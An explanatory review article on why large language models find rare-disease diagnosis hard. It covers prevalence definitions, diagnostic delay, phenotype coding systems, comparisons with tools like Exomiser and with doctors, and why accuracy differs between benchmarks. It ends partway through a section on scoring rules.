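# Why rare-disease diagnosis is hard for medical large language models: missing knowledge, weak concept understanding and limited clinical reasoning

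## Rare diseases, and how doctors and software look for them

The European Union defines a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people, while the United States sets the limit at fewer than 200,000 people in the whole country. There are thousands of rare diseases, and together they affect hundreds of millions of people. Most doctors will never have seen a case of most of them, so patients often wait years for a correct diagnosis. Large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text, seemed likely to help because their training text can include more medical literature than any doctor could read. These models do well on medical examinations, but when researchers give them the findings of a patient with a rare disease and ask for a diagnosis, the correct one is often missing. There are several competing explanations for this.

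### What counts as rare

The American threshold for a rare disease is somewhat higher than the European one. In *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019) calculated that the American threshold of 200,000 people equalled 86 per 100,000 when the Orphan Drug Act set it in 1983. The European threshold is 50 per 100,000. Rarity also depends on place. Tuberculosis is rare in the United States but a leading cause of death worldwide.

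Most rare diseases are ultra-rare, meaning they affect fewer than 1 person in a million. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues analysed Orphanet, a catalogue of rare diseases that the French medical research institute Inserm maintains, and found that 84.5% of the 3,585 diseases with usable prevalence data fell below that threshold. But 149 diseases accounted for about 80% of the patients, and 390 for more than 98%, so a doctor who meets a rare disease will usually meet one of a few hundred. For 2,496 of the 3,585 diseases, Orphanet had only reports of single cases, which give a doctor or a program very little to learn from.

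There is no agreed count of rare diseases. *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases* (Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues, 2026) gives Orphanet's July 2025 count as 6,527, while *How many rare diseases are there?* (Haendel, Vasilevsky and colleagues, 2020) reports 10,393. The figure people usually quote is about 7,000. Most of the gap comes from what is counted as one disease. Haendel and colleagues pooled several catalogues and counted only the most specific entries, so they included "tetralogy of Fallot" but not its parent, "congenital heart disease". Genetic subtypes of a single disease are also specific entries, and Lucano and colleagues object that such totals can count the same disease several times. They point out that Orphanet's own total would reach 9,784 if it added groups and subtypes to its diseases. Ana Rath of Orphanet is an author of both papers, so the disagreement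 is mainly about what the count is for. The lower count makes more sense for diagnosis from symptoms, because subtypes that differ only in the gene can look alike.

The share of rare diseases that are genetic also depends on definitions. Orphanet puts it at 72.2%, counting a disease as genetic if it has a known gene or clearly runs in families. The geneticist Carlos Ferreira earlier estimated 39%. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues explain that he counted only entries with a single named gene and divided them by a total that included disease groups and subtypes.

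### How long a diagnosis takes

The International Rare Diseases Research Consortium holds that doctors should be able to diagnose a known rare disease within a year, and calls anything longer a delay (Benito-Lozano, López-Villalba and colleagues, 2022, *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases*). Reported averages are much longer, and *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives four to eight years.

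For *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024) analyzed a European survey of 6,507 patients and relatives in 41 countries. The mean time from first symptom to confirmed diagnosis was 4.7 years, but the median was about nine months. Just over half of the patients were diagnosed within a year, while a quarter waited five years or more, which raised the mean.

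The measured time to diagnosis also depends on when counting starts. Faye and colleagues counted from the first symptom. A Romanian survey, *Diagnostic pathways and unmet healthcare needs in rare diseases*, counted from the first medical consultation, and nearly half of its respondents had a diagnosis within six months, while about a third waited a year or more. Faye and colleagues could only time people who had been diagnosed, so their figure excludes patients who are still undiagnosed. Expert centres estimate that up to half of all patients with a rare disease remain without a diagnosis after a full investigation.

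In the European data, the wait for a diagnosis varied with the age at which symptoms began, but did not differ significantly between diseases above and below 1 case per 100,000. People whose symptoms began between ages ten and nineteen waited 10.4 years on average, compared with 0.6 years for those whose symptoms began at fifty or later. Of the respondents, 73% reported at least one misdiagnosis, which the researchers defined broadly to include symptoms that doctors neglected or attributed to psychological causes.

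### From findings to a diagnosis

Mira, an invented patient, is twelve. She has been obese since she was a toddler and has had trouble seeing in the dark since she was eight. She was born with a sixth finger on her left hand, and a surgeon removed the finger before she could walk. Her hearing is normal. Nobody mentions the finger when she sees her family doctor, who gives advice on diet and sends her to an optician. Both steps are reasonable, because obesity and poor eyesight are common in children and usually unrelated.

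Doctors start with findings, such as symptoms and the results of examinations, scans and blood tests, and draw up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could explain them. They then order tests to distinguish between these diseases, and revise the list until one disease stands out and a test confirms it. With a rare disease, this process can fail when the doctor draws up the list, because a common illness explains each finding well enough. *Decoding Rarity* (Carbonari, Veltri and Guzzi, 2024) gives the example of hereditary transthyretin amyloidosis, in which an abnormal protein builds up in the organs. Doctors often mistake it for ordinary heart failure or nerve damage, and the organs suffer irreversible harm in the meantime.

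Mira's search for a diagnosis makes progress when a specialist asks about her birth. Night blindness, early obesity and an extra finger together suggest Bardet-Biedl syndrome, an inherited disease that can also damage the kidneys. The specialist orders genetic sequencing. Sequencing alone seldom gives a diagnosis, since a report can list hundreds of candidate variants and someone has to judge which of them fits the patient. One of Mira's variants is in a gene that can cause the syndrome, so the specialist examines her again for other signs of it, and a scan finds cysts in her kidneys. The expert recommendation *Leaving no patient behind!* calls this second look reverse phenotyping. Mira is diagnosed with Bardet-Biedl syndrome type 14.

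### The same patient in codes

A phenotype is an observable feature of a patient, such as a symptom, a sign or an abnormal test result. Software needs phenotypes in a fixed form, because one doctor writes "night blindness", another writes "nyctalopia", and Mira's mother says that her daughter bumps into furniture at dusk. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is a standard vocabulary that gives each phenotype its own code and uses "is-a" links to connect specific terms to more general ones. Mira's night blindness falls under "Abnormality of the eye" (HP:0000478), her extra finger under "Abnormality of limbs" (HP:0040064) and her kidney cysts under "Abnormality of the genitourinary system" (HP:0000119). A program can follow these links to work out that two different eye findings are related.

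The HPO team also keeps a phenotype profile for each of more than 8,100 rare diseases, according to *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* (Gargano, Matentzoglu and colleagues, 2023). The HPO has since grown to over 17,500 phenotypes and over 8,600 diseases (*Using GPT-4 to annotate the severity of all phenotypic abnormalities*). Almost all diagnostic software in clinical genetics now uses its vocabulary.

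Hospitals mostly code diseases with ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification, but only 6.4% of Orphanet's diseases have an exact counterpart there. Orphanet therefore gives each disease its own ORPHAcode. Atypical hemolytic uremic syndrome, which destroys red blood cells and injures the kidneys, is ORPHA:2134, and its entry includes synonyms and a short definition. Orphanet lists a disease only if it has a well-defined clinical picture and at least two patients described in the literature.

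OMIM (Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man), which grew out of a book that the geneticist Victor McKusick first published in 1966, is organised by gene. When different genes produce the same clinical picture, OMIM makes a separate entry for each, as *International Cooperation to Enable the Diagnosis of All Rare Genetic Diseases* explains. Variants in any of at least 22 genes can cause Bardet-Biedl syndrome, so Orphanet lists one disease where OMIM has a numbered series. Mira's entry in that series is OMIM:615991.

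Mondo merges 21 disease resources into one hierarchy, with links back to each (Vasilevsky, Toro and colleagues, 2025). Matching diseases by name alone would be unsafe. Orphanet and OMIM both list "Hoffman syndrome" as a synonym, but in Orphanet it means a disorder of the muscles and thyroid, and in OMIM an immune deficiency with limb defects. The line between a disease and a phenotype is also not always clear, since diabetes is both a disease in its own right and a feature of Bardet-Biedl syndrome. Mondo has a general entry for that syndrome, MONDO:0015229, and groups the gene-specific types under it. If a program answers "Bardet-Biedl syndrome" and the record lists type 14, a computer can therefore match the two.

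Mira's case can be recorded in a phenopacket, a standard file that lists one patient's phenotypes in coded form, often with the diagnosis and the causal variant. Hers would contain her sex, her age when symptoms began, codes for the four findings, a code for hearing loss marked as absent, her variant, and the diagnosis. The absence of hearing loss is useful evidence because Alström syndrome, another inherited disease, also causes obesity and failing sight in childhood, but usually causes hearing loss too. Four findings is a short record, though. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, assembled 5,213 phenopackets from published cases, with an average of 16 HPO terms each.

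### Two ways to rank diseases

A phenotype-driven tool, such as Exomiser or LIRICAL, compares Mira's coded findings with a profile of each disease, which lists the phenotypes that curators have collected from the literature. It scores each disease, in LIRICAL's case with likelihood ratios, and ranks the diseases by score. Bardet-Biedl syndrome should come out near the top. Alström syndrome also affects the eyes and weight but doesn't cause an extra finger, so it should rank lower. Exomiser can also use her genetic variants if they are available.

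The tool scores every disease in the table, however rare, but can never return one outside it. Someone first has to turn the doctor's notes into HPO terms, which Nguyen and colleagues call labour-intensive, and *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* warns that coarse or incomplete codes weaken the ranking. If Mira's doctor enters only "Abnormality of the eye", the tool can barely distinguish her disease from hundreds of others.

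A doctor can paste an unedited referral letter into a language model, ask for the ten most likely diseases and get a list in ordinary words. Any connection the model has between extra fingers and Bardet-Biedl syndrome is stored in numerical weights, which its developers set by training it on text, rather than in an explicit disease table. Nobody can look up the model's profile of a disease or correct one line of it. The model generates names without going through the known diseases one by one, and it can name a disease that does not fit the patient or does not exist.

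To compare the two approaches, Reese and colleagues wrote a program that turns a phenopacket into a short text giving the patient's sex, age at onset, age at the last examination, and the findings present and absent. Exomiser received the codes and the language models received the text, so that both had nearly the same information. The conversion also removed the language models' main advantage, because the text left out anything the doctor wrote that the codes didn't capture.

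### Scoring a ranked list

Both kinds of program return a ranked list of diseases, so researchers check where the correct one appears. Recall@k, which some papers call Hit@k or top-k accuracy, is the share of cases in which the correct disease is among the first k answers. Suppose program A ranks the correct disease first for Mira and fourth for another child, but omits it for an elderly man. Across these three patients, its Recall@1 is 1/3 and its Recall@10 is 2/3.

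Recall@10 gives the same credit for tenth place as for first. Mean reciprocal rank is finer. For each case, divide 1 by the rank of the correct disease, or write 0 if it is absent, and then take the average. For program A that is (1 + 1/4 + 0) / 3 = 0.42. The number can still hide a good deal, as a comparison with a program B on the same patients shows:

| Program | Rank of the correct disease | Recall@1 | Recall@10 | Mean reciprocal rank |
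|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, absent | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.42 |
| B | 2, 2, 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |

Program B never ranks the right disease first, but program A leaves it off the list for one patient. A would be better for someone who reads only the top answer, and B for a specialist who plans to check every candidate.

### Why language models might fail

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Granularity Concept Sparse Activation and Hierarchical Knowledge Graph Fusion Framework*, attribute the trouble that medical language models have with rare diseases to three weaknesses. They take these as their starting point and build a system to treat them together, without testing them one by one, so the three are best read as hypotheses:

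- **Missing knowledge.** The model has learned too little about the disease, perhaps because so little text about it exists.
- **Weak concept understanding.** The model has the facts about the disease but does not connect the patient's description with the right medical terms, so that "bumps into furniture at dusk" never becomes night blindness.
- **Limited clinical reasoning.** The model has the facts and the terms but weighs incomplete evidence badly, and settles for ordinary obesity in a girl who once had eleven fingers.

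All of these failures appear in a table of results as a correct disease missing from the list, but they need different remedies. More text about Bardet-Biedl syndrome will not help a model that already has the facts but misreads the mother's words.

Researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, often add outdated knowledge as a fourth cause. Orphanet added 738 new diseases between 2020 and 2025. A model cannot have learned about a disease first described after its training text ends, and it can name the disease only if someone supplies the description with the question.

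## How accurate language models are on rare diseases

Whether language models underperform on rare diseases depends on what they are compared with. Researchers have compared them with phenotype-driven software, doctors, models that had extra medical training and, less often, their own results on more common diseases. Models from 2024 were worse than the software at ranking diseases, but they matched or beat the doctors who took part in the tests.

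### Phenotype-driven tools

Reese and colleagues made the main comparison of language models with diagnostic software, using 5,213 patients from 726 publications who had 378 genetic diseases between them. They withheld the causal variants from every program, so Exomiser had to work from phenotypes alone. They scored the answers using Mondo and accepted a general disease name when the patient had one of its subtypes.

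| Program | Correct disease first | In the first three | In the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser, phenotypes only | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI, 2024) | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B (medical, 2024) | 19% | 28% | 31% |
| MedFound-176B (medical, 2024) | 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.25% |

The best language model, o1-preview, trailed Exomiser by 12 percentage points in how often it ranked the correct disease first, and by 22 points in how often it listed the disease in its first ten answers. When o1-preview didn't rank the correct disease first, it seldom listed it lower down, and for 63% of patients its first ten answers didn't include the disease. Exomiser's advantage would therefore have been larger for a specialist willing to check ten candidates. The other general models, GPT-4o, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, ranked the correct disease first less often than o1-preview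 but more often than Meditron3-70B.

Exomiser was also limited in this comparison because it did not have the patients' genetic variants. On 4,877 solved cases from Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project, where it also had variants, it ranked the correct gene first 82.6% of the time. Reese and colleagues did not test the language models with variants.

The *European Journal of Human Genetics* published the final version of the paper in February 2026. Reese and colleagues kept the same main figures, and the title still says that language models "have not reached" the accuracy of the older tools, although o1-preview dates from September 2024.

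Some of Exomiser's lead may come from sources shared by its disease profiles and the phenopackets used to test it. Both come from published articles, so a patient's own case report may have helped shape the profile that the tool matches the patient against. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, measured how much this can matter with a simple program that ranks diseases by the overlap between a patient's findings and each profile. They tested it on diseases that affect fewer than 1 person in 100,000. After they deleted every profile entry that rested only on the patient's own publication, the program put the right disease first in 25.6% of cases. Under a stricter rule for removing shared sources, the figure fell to 5.2%. Reese and colleagues describe no such check on Exomiser. Language models may have been trained on the same articles, which would bias the comparison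 the other way, and it's unclear which effect is larger. Several members of Reese's team belong to the Monarch Initiative, which develops Exomiser.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, ran the same 5,213 phenopackets through RaDaR, a 32-billion-parameter model they had trained on rare-disease cases. RaDaR's first five answers included the correct disease for 48.17% of patients, and they report that this beat every phenotype-driven tool they tried, including Exomiser and LIRICAL. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures. In Reese and colleagues' run, Exomiser had the correct disease in its first three answers for 46.3% of patients and in its first ten for 58.5%, so its score for the first five must lie between the two. Either Exomiser gained less than two percentage points from its fourth and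 fifth answers, or the two teams ran or scored it differently. RaDaR's training data also included 49,170 published case reports, which may include some of the test patients.

A general model provides better evidence that the lead of phenotype-driven tools is shrinking. The RaDaR study also tested gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on 1,196 phenotype-only cases from *RareBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Without specialist training, gpt-oss included the right disease in its first five suggestions for 55.02% of patients, more than RaDaR (53.93%) or any phenotype-driven tool.

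### Doctors

RareBench also compared GPT-4 with doctors on 75 patients with 16 rare diseases. The patients' records came from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, with any clues to the diagnosis removed. The doctors were 50 specialists from 23 leading Chinese hospitals, ten for each of the five departments that the patients came from. Four doctors diagnosed each patient, first from their own knowledge and then, where they were unsure, with the help of books and the web.

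GPT-4 and the doctors were about equally accurate on their first answer. Reading the same records, GPT-4 was right for 45.3% of patients, while the doctors were right for 40.7% unaided and 44.7% with books and the web. The gap was much larger over the first ten answers, where GPT-4 included the correct disease for 80.0% of patients and the aided doctors for only 52.4%. The doctors' score hardly rose between the first answer and the tenth, which suggests that they wrote short lists, so most of GPT-4's advantage here comes from always filling its list.

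The doctors saw only 75 of the benchmark's 2,185 patients, and those 75 were also easier to diagnose than most. Across all the patients, who had 421 different diseases, GPT-4 ranked the correct disease first in 32.3% of cases.

*Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much wider gap between models and physicians. The test used 152 published Chinese cases covering 66 rare diseases, after removing genetic results, biopsies and other findings that would have given the answer away. Four models each listed five diagnoses per case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet included the right one in 78.9% of cases, Gemini Advanced in 67.8%, GPT-4o in 63.2% and Llama 3.1 405B in 57.2%. The figure for "human physicians" was 26.3%.

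The physicians' score of 26.3% came from one kidney specialist. Ao and colleagues had recruited three senior kidney specialists, but two withdrew because the cases were too hard, and the third sometimes could not come up with five diagnoses. The cases included phenylketonuria, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and autoimmune encephalitis, which a kidney specialist would refer to another doctor in practice. The score therefore mostly measures how much one doctor knows outside their own field. The ranking of the four models doesn't depend on this score and is more useful.

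Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, made a fairer comparison that avoided both of these problems. They tested models and 42 orthopaedic doctors on 40 diseases that orthopaedic doctors are supposed to recognise, and counted only a single main diagnosis from doctors and models alike. ChatGPT-5.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each right in 36 of the 40 cases, or 90%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right in 67.5%, the senior doctors in 58.67% on average and the intermediate ones in 42.22%. However, the cases describe how each disease typically looks, because the researchers wrote them from symptom descriptions in a national registry, following a fixed template. The doctors also had no books or internet access.

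Real patients are less typical. The American Undiagnosed Diseases Network takes patients whose doctors could not diagnose them. Two language models found the diagnosis for 13.3% and 10.0% of its patients, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tools could shorten 'diagnostic odyssey' for patients with rare diseases* (2025). These rates are low, but higher than the 5.6% from earlier clinical review. On ordinary hospital notes, the open models in *MIMIC-RD* (2026) missed about 60% of the rare diseases present.

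A language model can lose to Exomiser and still beat specialists, partly because the two kinds of test require different skills. In Reese and colleagues' test, Exomiser worked from findings that a curator had already picked out of the case report and coded, whereas a doctor reads an unsorted record and has to think of the disease. Language models fall between the two, with wider reading than any doctor but no complete table of diseases to work through. In RareBench the doctors could use books and the web but, as far as the paper describes, not a phenotype-driven tool, and a geneticist with Exomiser would have been a much stronger opponent. The choice of patients also matters, because specialists do best on the diseases of their own department, so a test that mixes 66 diseases from all over medicine favours whoever has read most widely.

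The RaDaR team used old records to compare its model with doctors who had all their usual tools. They took 113 patients who had eventually received a rare-disease diagnosis at two Chinese hospitals, gave RaDaR the notes that existed at each visit, and let it name up to ten diseases. They then found the visit at which doctors first recorded suspecting the right disease. RaDaR named it at an earlier visit for 61.06% of patients, at the same visit for 25.66%, and never for 13.27%. On average, it was 1.87 months ahead of the doctors. The patients would not necessarily have been diagnosed that much sooner, because their doctors would still have had to pick the right disease from up to ten at each visit and act on it. The sample included only patients with a confirmed rare disease, so the test can't show how many people with ordinary illnesses would have received an alarming list.

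### Medical models and general models

Extra medical training did not help in most of these tests. In Reese and colleagues' comparison, all three medical models scored below all four general ones. The best medical model, Meditron3-70B, ranked the correct disease first in 19% of cases, not far behind the general models. MedFound-176B did so in 0.1% of cases, or about five of 5,213 patients, and included the correct disease in its first ten answers for about thirteen.

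MedFound's low score probably reflects more than missing knowledge. The six small models in RareBench, which have at most 7 billion parameters, ranked the correct disease first in 5.0% to 11.4% of cases. MedFound has 176 billion parameters and was trained on medical text, so it would be surprising if it had learned so much less. The prompt is not an obvious cause, since Reese and colleagues tried both their standard prompt and one in MedFound's published format and kept the better result. The output may be the problem, because a model that has learned medicine but has had little training in following instructions may continue the case description, or ramble, instead of giving the list of disease names that the scoring program needs.

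Another medical model, BioMistral-7B, had a similar problem when Jiang and colleagues tested it. It gave a properly formed list of five diagnoses in only about 0.4% of cases. They still credited it with the correct first answer for 36.0% of patients with the less rare diseases, so it had some relevant knowledge despite the bad formatting. A stricter scoring program might have found almost no correct answers. It is still unclear whether MedFound had such knowledge too. Its developers had described a version tuned for diagnosis, but Reese and colleagues could not obtain it. The version they tested could not do the task as they set it, but its 0.1% score is weak evidence of what it had learned. Reese and colleagues put all the models' responses online, so anyone could read MedFound's answers and find out.

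The fairest way to test whether medical training helps is to compare a medical model with the model its developers started from. Jiang and colleagues compared OpenBioLLM-8B, a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama with further training on medical text, with the ordinary Llama. On diseases that affect fewer than 1 person in 100,000, OpenBioLLM-8B ranked the correct disease first in 3.6% of cases, against 4.6% for Llama. In RareBench, BioMistral-7B ranked the correct disease first slightly less often than Mistral-7B (6.5% against 7.2%) and included it in its first ten answers clearly less often (12.3% against 18.9%), though the formatting trouble may explain some of the difference.

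Size seems to matter more than medical training. OpenBioLLM-70B had the same medical training as the 8-billion-parameter version and reached 6.7% on the rarer diseases. Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, reached 7.6%, the best of the five medical models in that part of the test. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model with 284 billion parameters, reached 15.8%. Reese and colleagues also suspected that the general models did better because they were bigger and had cost more to train.

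RaDaR is the exception. It was trained on descriptions of patients with rare diseases, each paired with the diagnosis, whereas most medical models learn from textbooks, articles and examination questions. On early-stage case descriptions, from before the decisive test results, RaDaR included the right disease in its first five suggestions for 42.53% of patients, compared with 38.40% for the general model gpt-oss-120b and 28.53% for Baichuan-M2. RaDaR had trained on cases from the same collection, so its result on real records from Peking Union Medical College Hospital is more convincing. It scored 66.92% there, a modest lead over gpt-oss-120b's 62.13%.

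### Rare diseases and common ones

A clean test of whether rarity itself makes diagnosis harder would give one model descriptions of patients with rare and common diseases, all written in the same way, and report its accuracy on each group separately. No study seems to do quite this. RareBench comes close, with 527 hospital records, 60 from patients with rare diseases and 467 from patients with common diseases that look similar. GPT-4 ranked the right disease first in 46.1% of the records, but the paper's main results combine the two groups.

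The closest evidence on recent closed models comes from *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.4 questioned 50 simulated patients. Their conditions came from a list of 49, most of them ordinary, which was divided into thirds by how common the conditions are. GPT-5.4 was right for 11 of 20 patients in the most common third, 12 of 17 in the middle third and 7 of 13 in the least common. These results show no trend, and one more correct diagnosis in the least common third would have raised its score by eight points. Few of the conditions even in that third would count as rare diseases. In a further test, with patients that the models had generated, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both did worse on the less common diseases, again with 50 patients for each.

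Jiang and colleagues have far more data, but they compare rarer diseases with less rare ones and include no common diseases. They drew 2,000 patients from a later release of the phenopacket collection that Reese and colleagues had used, and looked up how common each disease is in Orphanet. Nguyen and colleagues had asked for this kind of breakdown by prevalence in their meta-analysis. The table gives the share of patients for whom each program ranked the right disease first.

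| Program | Diseases affecting at least 1 in 100,000 | Diseases affecting fewer than 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues' matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Exomiser, phenotypes only | 21.2% | 13.3% |

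Every language model did much worse on the rarer diseases, while the matching program lost only a few points. The researchers split the patients more finely for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general model from Alibaba. Its first diagnosis was correct for 45.8% of patients whose disease affects 1 to 9 people in 100,000, 18.2% of those whose disease affects 1 to 9 in a million, and 0.4% (3 of 703) of those with ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than 1 in a million.

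Much of the drop in accuracy from the less rare group to the rarer group comes from a few well-known diseases. The less rare group contains only 81 diseases, and one of them, neurofibromatosis type 1, accounts for 405 of the group's 1,167 patients in the full collection. It is a textbook disease with conspicuous skin signs, and a model that recognises it gets about a third of the group's cases right. When Jiang and colleagues gave each disease equal weight, the small models' score on the less rare group fell from about 40% to about 10%, and the drop to the rarer group shrank from 9–25-fold to 2–6-fold. Accuracy is still lower on the rarer group, but the 25-fold figure mostly reflects neurofibromatosis type 1.

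On RareArena, however, a large set of cases taken from published case reports, its makers found that accuracy did not fall as diseases became rarer. Instead, it was higher for diseases that PubMed articles mention more often. Jiang and colleagues respond that every disease in RareArena has a published report by construction, so a disease's rarity in the population is no longer a good guide to how much has been written about it. Neither team could examine the models' training data.

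Language models are fairly good at detecting that a patient has some rare disease, which is a separate skill from naming it. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than RaDaR, tested how well 16 language models score the risk of a rare disease from what a doctor learns at a first visit. GPT-5 reached an AUC of 0.905, meaning that it scores a random patient with a rare disease above a random patient without one about nine times in ten. RareLens's own screening model reached 0.917. At its chosen threshold, it caught 77.8% of the rare-disease patients and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the others.

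About 27% of patients in the study data had a rare disease, so 82% of the alarms were correct. With the same error rates in a clinic where 1% of patients had a rare disease, only about one in nine alarms would be correct.

### What has changed since these tests

Most of the published gaps were measured on models that have since been replaced, and newer studies rarely repeat the older tests. GPT-5 put the right disease first for 57.1% of 8,567 patients in the RareLens data using only first-visit information, and for 81.0% once it also had laboratory and imaging results. These scores are not directly comparable with o1-preview's 23.6%, because o1-preview saw a list of coded findings, while GPT-5 read descriptions of the patients. When RaDaR's input was cut from full hospital records to phenotypes only, its score fell from 66.92% to 35.07% at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, and by as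 much or nearly as much at two other hospitals. A different input can therefore change a score as much as a new generation of models can. Many of the RareLens cases also come from published reports, which GPT-5 may have seen in training.

Nobody seems to have published rare-disease results for OpenAI's GPT-6 series, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5, or Google's Gemini 4. The newest models with usable figures are DeepSeek-V4, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figures for the last two come only from the small simulated test, in which each was right for 60% of 50 patients.

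The accuracy gap between models and doctors has changed most. In 2024, GPT-4 roughly tied with specialists on the first answer. By 2026, three models beat senior orthopaedic doctors by 31 points, though the test used written cases and allowed no reference works. The gap between rarer and less rare diseases has narrowed but not closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about twice as high on the less rare diseases as on the rarer ones, while the small models had scored at least nine times as high. Letting DeepSeek-V4-Pro reason before answering added 1.9 points on the patients it answered in both modes. The table shows a larger gain because the model ran out of room on some of the hardest cases and returned no answer.

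The gap between language models and diagnostic software most needs measuring again. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored above Exomiser in both of Jiang and colleagues' groups, but Exomiser was ranking genes and the model was ranking diseases, so the scores are not strictly comparable. On the rarer diseases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 3 to 7 points below Jiang and colleagues' own matching program, which is within the margin of error, and it would have scored above the program under the stricter rule for shared sources. No published study appears to have tested GPT-5 or a later GPT model, or a current Claude or Gemini, on the original 5,213 cases with the original scoring. The experiment would not be difficult, because the cases and prompts are all public.

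## Why reported accuracy differs so much between studies

Nguyen and colleagues searched for every study up to February 2026 that reported Recall@1 for language models diagnosing rare diseases. They took 19 results from the 15 studies they found and calculated a pooled average Recall@1 of 43.3%. The results cover 39,529 cases, but that total counts about 10,000 cases twice because four of the studies ran two systems on the same patients.

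The average is a poor guide to what any one study will find. The 19 results range from 19.3% to 82.0%, and Nguyen and colleagues estimated that 99.6% of the variation between them was not due to chance. A figure that high is common when studies have thousands of cases, because chance then has little effect on each result. The spread is more informative, and it implies that another study could report an accuracy anywhere from about 10% to about 80%.

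### One benchmark, several tests

Results differ almost as much on a single benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues give a range of 14.6% to 65.8% for RareBench, though their list of studies also includes a system called MEDDxAgent that scored 82.0% on 100 RareBench cases. Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023, scored 14.6% working alone. DeepRare, an agent system in which a language model consults tools and databases in several steps before it answers, scored 65.8%. Across all the studies, systems with some form of help (tools, retrieved documents, or further training on medical cases) averaged 52.5%, compared with 35.4% for models working alone.

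The patients also differ, even among studies that use RareBench. Chen and colleagues, who built it, used 2,185 patients for the main diagnostic task, 1,122 from four public collections and the rest from Peking Union Medical College Hospital. Later teams have tested their systems on about 1,200 of these patients, on 100, or on 200 from one of the public collections.

Gemini Pro's results show how much the choice of patients matters. It ranked the right disease first for 14.6% of all 2,185 patients, but for 36.0% of the 75 hospital patients whom doctors also diagnosed. Adding three similar patients and their diagnoses to each prompt raised the score on those 75 to 62.7%. The similar patients came from RareBench's own collections, which average about five patients per disease, so a prompt could include someone else with the same disease. Other changes to the prompt mattered far less. GPT-4 scored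 32.3% with a plain question, 30.4% with three random solved cases and 33.2% when told to think step by step.

### The mix of diseases

Nguyen and colleagues looked up how common the diseases in each test set are, using Orphanet's prevalence data.

| Test set | Ultra-rare share of diseases | Patients per disease | Recall@1, best models working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenopacket Store | 52.8% | 7.2–8.5 | 19.9–23.6% |
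| MAC Medline | 30.1% | 1.0 | 16.2–19.7% |
| RareBench | 29.3% | 3.7 | 32.3–46.0% |
| Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7% | 2.3 | 64.5% |

The Phenopacket Store is the public collection from which Reese and colleagues took their 5,213 cases. The Chinese list is the set of 152 cases on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than one kidney specialist. Leaving out MAC Medline, accuracy rises as the share of ultra-rare diseases falls. Nguyen and colleagues fitted a line through the results and found that accuracy fell by 5.8 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the ultra-rare share. The line accounted for about half of the variation.

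This explains only part of the difference between the pooled scores on RareBench (52.0%) and the Phenopacket Store (21.7%). The line predicts a gap of about 14 points, but the actual gap is 30. Some of the rest arises because two of the six RareBench results are from systems with help, while both Phenopacket Store results are from models working alone. The four RareBench results from models working alone average about 44%, which reduces the gap to 22 points.

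The ultra-rare shares are also approximate. They are percentages of diseases, not patients, and Nguyen and colleagues found a prevalence for only 49.1% of the diseases in the Phenopacket Store, compared with 88% to 91% in the other sets.

### How many patients share a disease

MAC Medline and RareBench have nearly the same share of ultra-rare diseases, but models working alone score about twice as high on RareBench. One difference is that almost every patient in MAC Medline has a different disease, so no single disease can raise a model's score the way neurofibromatosis type 1 did in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

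Including many patients with the same disease in a test set doesn't always raise scores. The Phenopacket Store has seven or eight patients per disease and some of the lowest scores. Each additional patient gives the disease more weight, which raises the score of a model that can diagnose it and lowers the score of one that can't. DeepRare scored 73% on RAMEDIS, the part of RareBench that covers metabolic diseases, with about eight patients for each. It scored 29% on MIMIC-IV-Rare, a set of hospital cases covering 355 diseases.

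Results can also differ widely between hospitals, even with the same model and scoring. RaDaR, a model built by Chen and colleagues, included the right disease in its first five answers for 84.07% of patients at Xijing Hospital in China, but for only 48.08% at KK Women's and Children's Hospital in Singapore. The Xijing sample had 27 patients with 10 diseases, while the Singapore sample had 61 patients with 42 diseases. Differences in the patients' ages and the style of the records probably also contributed.

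### What counts as a correct answer

Mira's recorded diagnosis is Bardet-Biedl syndrome type 14. Suppose a model sees only her symptoms and answers "Bardet-Biedl syndrome". A doctor without her genetic results could not be more precise, but some studies would mark the answer wrong.

| Scoring rule | Score for "Bardet-Biedl syndrome" |
|---|---|
| Exact match with her OMIM entry | Wrong |
| Reese and colleagues' matching through Mondo | Correct |
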